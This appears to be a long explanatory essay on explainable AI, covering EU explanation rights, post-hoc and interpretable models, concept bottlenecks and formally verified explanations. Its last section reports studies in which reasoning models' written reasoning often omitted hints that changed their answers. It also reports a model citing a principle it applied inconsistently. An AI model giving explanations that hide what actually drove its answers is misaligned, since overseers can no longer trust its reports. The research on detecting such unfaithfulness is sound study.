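The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this entitled people to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "right to an explanation" comes from one of the regulation's recitals, which are introductory and not legally binding.

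A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

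The words "actually applied" make it hard to defend a surrogate that merely gives the same answers as the model. A lender could argue that the surrogate is a readable summary of the real procedure, but would then have to show that it uses the same data in roughly the same way.

The court's suggestion doesn't use a surrogate. "With income and credit history both at 0.40, you would have passed" is a claim about the predictor's output, so the lender can check it by running the predictor once, without knowing how it works inside. The statement is still local, and many others like it would also be true. An applicant would learn more from a list of changes that are realistic for them than from the single nearest change.

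The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must hand the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg concluded from their proofs that groups of users can't audit explanations without more access to the model. This procedure could give the authority or court enough access to audit them.

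Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions made using high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a "clear and meaningful" account of the AI system's role and the main basis for the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR's rules mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most when an official or bank employee decides with the help of an AI system.

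The legal wording suggests that such an explanation must accurately describe the whole decision, including what the human did with the system's output. If a loan officer refuses everyone with a rating below 0.40, "the rating was 0.30 and the officer followed it" describes the system's role correctly, but the applicant learns very little from it. Adding a list of SHAP values would give more detail but might not explain the decision, especially if the officer never saw them. Courts have yet to work out how specific the explanation has to be.

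Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter. That chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so delaying it could mean that the right in Article 86 covers few systems in the meantime.

French law shows the risk of requiring too literal an explanation. Since 2016, people affected by a public body's algorithmic decision have been able to ask for the data it used, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to their own case, and the operations it carried out. For a points system, these details explain the decision well. For a deep network, a printout of the weights would not help the citizen understand the decision. A surrogate model's coefficients would not meet the requirement,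 because they are not the parameters of the system that made the decision.

### When the explainer has something to defend

A materials scientist looking at a heat map wants to know whether the network is wrong. A lender explaining why it refused a loan may have to defend the decision later, and would often prefer an explanation that raises no further questions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that whether post-hoc explanations are useful depends on this difference in motives.

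Post-hoc methods give different explanations for the same decision, the explanations depend on settings such as the baseline, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. The firm that owns the predictor chooses the method and its settings, and the recipient sees only the result. The firm can therefore, without lying, report a correctly calculated explanation that happens to suit it. Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that such explanations can't provide the transparency the law seeks when the two sides have opposed interests, although they can be useful when everyone wants to find the problem.

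Legislators could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, though US rules let the lender choose. A fixed method would stop firms from picking the most convenient explanation, but applicants could still be left without an answer to their question, as the notice that mentioned only income shows. Claims about what would have changed the outcome are easier to check, because an authority with access to the predictor can test one by entering the changed record, and the firm has no baseline to choose.

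## Explanations tied to the predictor

A lender whose model is a short list of rules has no explainer, baseline or sampling width to choose, because it can show applicants the rules themselves. Rudin's case against separate explanations depends on such models being accurate enough to use. Her main example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
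2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these three rules and the default by searching for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

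With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule is included only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

The model predicts "no arrest" for a 22-year-old with one prior offence because none of its three rules applies, and this is exactly how it reached the prediction. Anyone can see from the rules that sex matters only between the ages of 18 and 20, and that the seriousness of the current charge doesn't matter. COMPAS doesn't use the current charge either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and a judge who doesn't know can't adjust for it.

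Publishing the rules doesn't make the predictions stable. The prediction for a man with no prior offences changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday. But anyone can see this jump in the rules and object to it, and it can't be attributed to a separate explanation model.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

The rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives in Broward County, although COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but we can't conclude much about neural networks from it, because experts designed COMPAS by hand from a questionnaire. There is some evidence that more complex models wouldn't do much better on these records. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with a separate term for every feature and every pair of features,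 and these reached only 67% accuracy on COMPAS data.

More broadly, Rudin finds that simple models usually do about as well as deep networks on carefully prepared tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she allows that one may exist.

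A readable model can still be less accurate. When Refaeli and colleagues let their networks combine up to four features in one term instead of two, accuracy on a bicycle-hire dataset rose from 0.916 to 0.930. People can plot a term with two features as a surface, but not one with four. Whether a gain of 1.4 points justifies losing that plot depends on the use, and often nobody has measured the difference in accuracy. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model does equally well.

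Unlike the columns of a table, the pixels of an image have no meaning individually. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is darker than 0.3" is easy to read but doesn't explain a prediction, so a network first has to turn pixels into something people can name. A model that classifies texts by counting words can be readable, but translating a paragraph takes more than a short list of rules. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. In practice, this usually means putting a readable last step on top of a deep network.

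### Networks that predict through their explanation

Contextual explanation networks, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues introduced in 2017, and the self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a year later both have such a last step. A deep network writes a new linear formula for each input, and that formula makes the prediction:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

Here the $h_i(x)$ are features that a person can understand, and the $\theta_i(x)$ are the weights that the deep network computes for this input. A contextual network can take the features and weights from different sources, for example by computing weights from a satellite image of a village and applying them to a household's survey answers. This formula computes the model's output, so its fidelity at the input is perfect by construction, whereas LIME's linear formula only approximates the output.

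That is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. For the lender's applicant at (0.51, 0.50), the weights (0, 1) give the correct rating of 0.50. So do the weights (0.98, 0). A network could set

$$\theta_1(x) = \frac{\min(x_1, x_2)}{x_1}, \qquad \theta_2(x) = 0,$$

and rate every applicant with a non-zero income correctly, while reporting that credit history never counts. Credit history does count, but it enters through the weight on income, where the applicant can't see it.

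Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deal with this during training. By the product rule, when the features are the inputs themselves, the true slope of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \theta_j(x) + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The sum on the right is the influence that the reported weights leave out, and their method penalises the network for it. For the weights (0.98, 0), the gradient is (0, 1), so the gap has length 1.40. For the weights (0, 1), the gap is zero. The penalty favours weights that leave nothing out, but these are just the gradient and are as unstable as it is. Training also trades the penalty off against accuracy, so a network may keep some hidden influence if that improves its predictions.

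Prototype networks explain a prediction by pointing to examples. The network compares patches of a new photograph with patches stored from training images, and adds up the similarity scores for each class. An explanation such as "This is a cardinal because its head resembles this head" therefore describes the actual calculation. But the network measures similarity as a distance between activations deep inside it. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression and barely visible noise can change these distances a great deal, so two patches that look identical to a person can get a low similarity score. The explanation reports the score correctly, but the reader mistakes it for a measure of visible resemblance. Stored examples can still be useful. They helped the students in Hase and Bansal's study predict how a change to the input would affect the model's output.

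In other designs, a selector picks a few features and passes only those to the part that makes the prediction. The prediction can still depend on the other features, because the selector's choice can encode the answer. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose income and credit history scores are both at least 0.40, and the selector may pass on only one score. It could pass on income for every applicant who should be approved and credit history for every applicant who should be rejected. The second part could then get every decision right without using the value of either score. It couldn't do this from the values alone, since no single score can show that both are high enough. One check is to train a new second part on randomly chosen features, so that it can't learn the code, and then test whether it predicts accurately from the selector's choices.

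Concept bottleneck networks first estimate named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predict the class from those estimates alone. The estimates can leak other information in a similar way. For example, a lender's network with one concept, "adequate income", could give 0.91 to people with adequate income and good credit, give 0.81 to people with adequate income and bad credit, and approve everyone above 0.85. Both scores indicate adequate income, but the difference between them reflects credit. Rounding the estimates to yes or no would prevent this but make the network less accurate.

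### Concepts with the wrong names

Training a concept bottleneck from scratch requires images labeled for every concept, which are expensive. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks avoid most of the expense. They keep a trained network frozen, learn a projection from its activations to concept scores, and train a new classifier on the scores. The result is a new predictor that depends on its concept scores, although the scores might not measure what their names suggest.

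Accuracy can't settle this. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random combinations of activations. On the photographs of CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. The reason is simple algebra. Suppose two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ determine a rating of $0.6a_1 + 0.4a_2$, and the "concepts" are $c_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Then

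$$0.6a_1 + 0.4a_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}c_1 - \tfrac{1}{15}c_2.$$

We could call $c_1$ "punctual" and $c_2$ "polite", and the classifier would work perfectly. With enough random concepts, a classifier can recover all the information the original network encoded.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested directly whether the concept scores match their names. They used artificial pictures of single objects from 36 classes, each with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the classifier that had learned to use the scores with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If the scores match their names, both classifiers will do well.

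| Labels used to learn the concepts | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels, a quarter of them corrupted at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
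| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use surrogate labels, generated automatically by models that connect images with words. None of the failures show up with the learned classifier. Grounding DINO's 85% is weak evidence that it detects concepts well, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and a model that rarely detects anything is usually right. When the correct rule replaces the learned classifier, Grounding DINO's accuracy is barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

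A quarter of the labels can be wrong without much harm, provided the errors follow no pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on surrogate labels $\tilde c$ still leads to the right projection if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c(x))\,a(x)\big] = 0,$$

where $c$ is the true label and $a(x)$ are the activations. A model that reports a boat whenever it sees water breaks this condition, and the bottleneck learns to detect water under the name "boat". Randomly flipped labels don't quite satisfy the condition either, because a flip can only turn a present concept into an absent one or the reverse. But a concept that is present still gets the label "yes" three times out of four, against one in four for a concept that is absent, so a cut-off at one half separates them.

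The paper suggests ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. By this measure Grounding DINO is the best of the three (0.142) and DINOv3 the worst (0.155), the reverse of the order in the table's last column. The differences are small and the bottlenecks were not all of the same design, but the measure should not yet be used alone to choose a labelling model. The paper's check for concepts learned from different pictures looks more useful. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart, and the easier this is, the less the concepts should be trusted. The estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the errors, and it needs no concept labels for the task.

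### Explanations with a proof

A hospital or bank that wants to keep its existing network can look for an explanation with a guarantee. Take an input $x$ and a set $S$ of its features. $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

$$\text{class}(z) = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S \text{ and } |z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all other } i.$$

As long as the features in $S$ keep their values, nothing that happens to the others within $\epsilon$ can alter the decision. The set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. The usual method works by elimination:

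1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Release one feature and ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, whether any permitted change could now alter the class.
3. If no change could, leave that feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

The refused applicant scored 0.30 for income and 0.35 for credit history, where each score can be anything from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.40. If we let income vary first, the rating still can't exceed 0.35, so credit history alone guarantees the refusal. If we let credit history vary first, income alone guarantees it. Both explanations are provably correct and minimal, but an applicant needs both to see that both scores have to rise.

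Methods that search for sufficient features by sampling usually fail to find them. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked explanations of 100 images from each of three collections. Explanations from the Anchors method were sufficient for 25%, 3% and 17% of the images, and those from SIS, another sampling method, for 22%, 0% and 6%. Their own method produced sufficient explanations every time, but took between two minutes and nearly three hours per image, while Anchors took about a second or less. Their method saves time by merging similar units into a smaller network whose output range always contains the original's, so anything proved about the smaller network also holds for the original.

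Shortcuts of this kind produce longer explanations. Suppose the lender's approved applicant at (0.51, 0.50) may gain or lose 0.05 on each score. The rating can't fall below 0.45, so the approval is safe and the minimal explanation is empty. A fast verifier that tracks only ranges computes that $x_1$ lies between 0.46 and 0.56 and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ between 0 and 0.11, so the rating lies between 0.35 and 0.56. Because it treats the two terms as independent, it can't rule out a refusal. With income fixed at 0.51, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.51 and the proof succeeds, so the verifier reports income as the explanation, which is sufficient but unnecessary.

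### How large a network solvers can handle

Solvers are already fast for networks trained on tabular data. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that all 3,755 extractions succeeded, with an average time of 0.24 seconds for explanations of the kind defined above. But these explanations listed about 20 features on average, which is a lot for an applicant to read.

Image classifiers are much harder to explain. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) explained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten units, about 8,000 weights, in 14 seconds. The average explanation contained 224 of the 784 pixels. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an established method called VeriX failed on most image tasks at 200 units per layer, though it still worked on medical data. That paper's own explanations are logical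 formulas that can take up hundreds of megabytes, far more than anyone could read.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network for colour photographs, with just over 100,000 weights in its largest layer. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their approximate method took about 32 minutes per image and proved that 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary without changing the prediction, provided no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 255. The explanation still included more than half the picture. The proof does not show that the 476 pixels are irrelevant, because larger changes to them might alter the prediction.

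A narrower guarantee can be verified for larger networks. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user choose which wrong class to guard against, since some errors are more dangerous than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, for example, is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their method finds pixels that push the network towards the chosen class and verifies that changing them by up to $\epsilon$ can't make the network predict it. This took about a minute for digit classifiers with up to 693,802 weights. The network could still switch to another wrong class, or to the chosen one if pixels elsewhere in the image change.

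Verifiers themselves are tested on far bigger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition whose test problems included VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights. Some of the test problems involve changing only a single pixel. The organisers set these problems as challenges, so their size doesn't show what the tools can solve. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers. An explanation also needs many proofs. If each proof took 100 seconds, the competition's time limit for those transformers, checking 1,024 pixels one by one would take about 28 hours.

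Designing the predictor with the proof in mind makes the search much easier. In an additive network, each feature contributes its own term to the score, so the worst-case drops from changing different features add up. Suppose an applicant passes by a margin of 1.0, and changing each of four features could lower the score by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can lower it by at most 0.9 in total, so the applicant passes whatever their values, and the smallest explanation is the fourth feature alone. When features interact, we can't add up the drops this way. Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest explanation is then as hard, in the worst case, as for an unrestricted network, even if each term combines only a few features.

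The method avoids this problem by keeping interactions within small, separate groups of features. On a German credit dataset, it needed 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds, compared with 66% and 3,064 seconds for ordinary elimination. Accuracy was 72.5%, the same as for the network with every pairwise interaction.

Proofs can also improve attributions. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, and on one dataset its running time grew only in proportion to the network's size. This removes the sampling error from SHAP, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still holds because it applies to exact Shapley values.

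### Language models that explain themselves

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the same network writes both the answer and the explanation, without a separate explanation model. The network produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to describe the computation behind the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and tested how often that reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in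 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that a hint had changed it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests work only when models follow the hints, and newer models follow them less often. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning was faithful. Mayne and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, much as Hase and Bansal did with students.

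One of their questions describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. A model answers and explains its answer. Other language models, acting as observers, then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in one or two respects, with and without having seen the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

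where $A$ is the observers' accuracy. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, observers became 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

An explanation might help because it gives good reasons for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The drop was statistically clear in all five families, so the models do seem to have some self-knowledge. But the unrelated models' explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of it is evidence that models tend to answer for similar reasons.

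Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. For the models whose rates the paper lists, 6% to 15% of explanations led all the observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one (6%) and highest on predicting diabetes (43%).

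The two studies can both be right, because explanations can improve observers' accuracy on average while hiding a particular influence. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, which removes 30% of the errors. If a hidden hint appeared in 2% of the questions and made the observers get all of those wrong, their accuracy would fall by at most two points, and the explanations would still remove at least 20% of the errors. The surrogate that was wrong about every applicant with a foreign credit history had the same problem. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

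An auditor could still learn a lot from reading many of a model's explanations. If a hint appears in a quarter of the explanations for answers that relied on it, independently each time, the chance that 20 such explanations all omit it is 0.3%. But as with heat maps that can't show a blurred background, reading more explanations won't reveal an influence that never appears in them. To detect it, the auditor would have to add or remove the suspected influence and check whether the answers change.

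### Which tie closes which gap

| Tie between explanation and predictor | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the whole predictor | Faithfulness for every input | Abrupt changes between similar inputs |
| A deep network feeds a readable last step | Exact output at every input | Weights, concepts or similarities that don't mean what they seem to |
| A solver proves the explanation | A stated property on a stated set of inputs | Long explanations, and several correct ones for the same decision |
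| A language model explains itself | Nothing by construction | Reasons that have little to do with the answer |

Rudin's argument about separation holds fully only for the first row of the table. When a network's last step is readable, the separation moves inside the network, between the activations and the names people give them. A solver that proves its explanations is a separate procedure run on a finished network, so the explanations are post-hoc, but what they guarantee is certain. This suggests that trust depends on whether somebody can check the explanation against the predictor, which a separate explainer makes harder but not impossible.

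None of the four ways of tying an explanation to the predictor makes it stable. A rule list's explanation changes abruptly at a birthday, self-explaining weights change sign at the lender's border, and a minimal explanation depends on the order in which the solver releases the features.
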